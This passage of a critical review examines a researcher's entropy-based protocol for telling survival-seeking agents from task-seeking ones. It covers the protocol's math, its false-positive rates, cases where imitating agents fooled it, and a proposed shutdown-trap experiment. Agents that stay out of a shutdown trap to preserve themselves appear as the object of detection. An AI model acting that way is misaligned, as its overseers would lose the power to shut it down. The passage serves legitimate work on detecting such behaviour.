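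Here *h*<sub>*j*</sub> is the state of hidden unit *j*, and *a*<sub>*j*</sub>(*v*) is how strongly the data push it one way or the other. The term with Γ, which Altman sets to 0.5, keeps the unit from settling completely. Every term concerns only one hidden unit. To link two of them, the formula would need a term such as *h*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub>, and it has none. The consequence follows in three steps:

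1. The energy is a sum of eight separate energies, one for each hidden unit.
2. Altman calculates the state of the hidden units from the exponential of this energy. The exponential of such a sum is a product, so the joint state is just the eight separate states side by side.
3. The entropy of four units is therefore the sum of their four separate entropies, and the two halves carry no information about each other.

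Eight separately tossed coins behave the same way. Any four of them have four bits of entropy, although nothing links them to the other four. If each hidden unit can be +1 or −1, and we use Altman's settings and natural logarithms, the formula gives the following values.

| Push from the data on each unit | Entropy of one unit | Entropy of four units | Link between the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 2.33 | 0 |
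| 1 | 0.32 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0 |

A high score therefore means that the data leave the individual units undecided, not that the units are closely connected. Adding a linking term wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the entropy of one half would still include the ordinary randomness of its own units. A better measure would be the *mutual information* between the halves, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole. (If the code that Altman released contains a linking term that the paper leaves out, the criticism would apply to the paper but not to the experiment.)

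Altman could reply that his measure is justified by its results, since a score can separate two groups of agents even if its inventor is wrong about why. But the protocol uses only the agents' recorded behaviour, so a survival agent and a task agent with identical records would get identical scores. The differences it detected must therefore be in behaviour, such as how close the agents stayed to the goal, and a much simpler measure might have detected them too. Altman's comparisons with simpler models don't settle this, because he scored those models by their average activity or similar quantities, not by entropy.

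The protocol also makes many mistakes outside the main comparison. It wrongly identified 40% of "high-entropy" control agents as having a final goal of survival. If it misidentified ordinary programs at the same rate, and 10 programs in 1,000 had this goal, it would flag those 10 and 396 others. It misidentified agents that imitated survival agents 40% to 75% of the time. When Altman applied the trained machine to agents in a corridor instead of a grid, the survival agents scored slightly lower than the task agents.

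In another experiment, Altman gradually increased the weight that agents placed on survival, and their average entropy rose from about 0.60 to 0.84. The trend was fairly strong, but scores varied so much at each weight that one could learn little about an agent from a single score. Even agents that cared only about survival averaged far below 1.97, the threshold that agents had to exceed in the main experiment.

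Altman accepts that the protocol isn't ready for use outside the laboratory. A more informative experiment would change the agents' options so that entering the shutdown trap opened a gate and let a second agent reach the goal more often than the first one could. If it understood how the gate worked, an agent that wanted the task done would enter the trap and one that wanted only to survive would stay out, so we could tell them apart by what they did.
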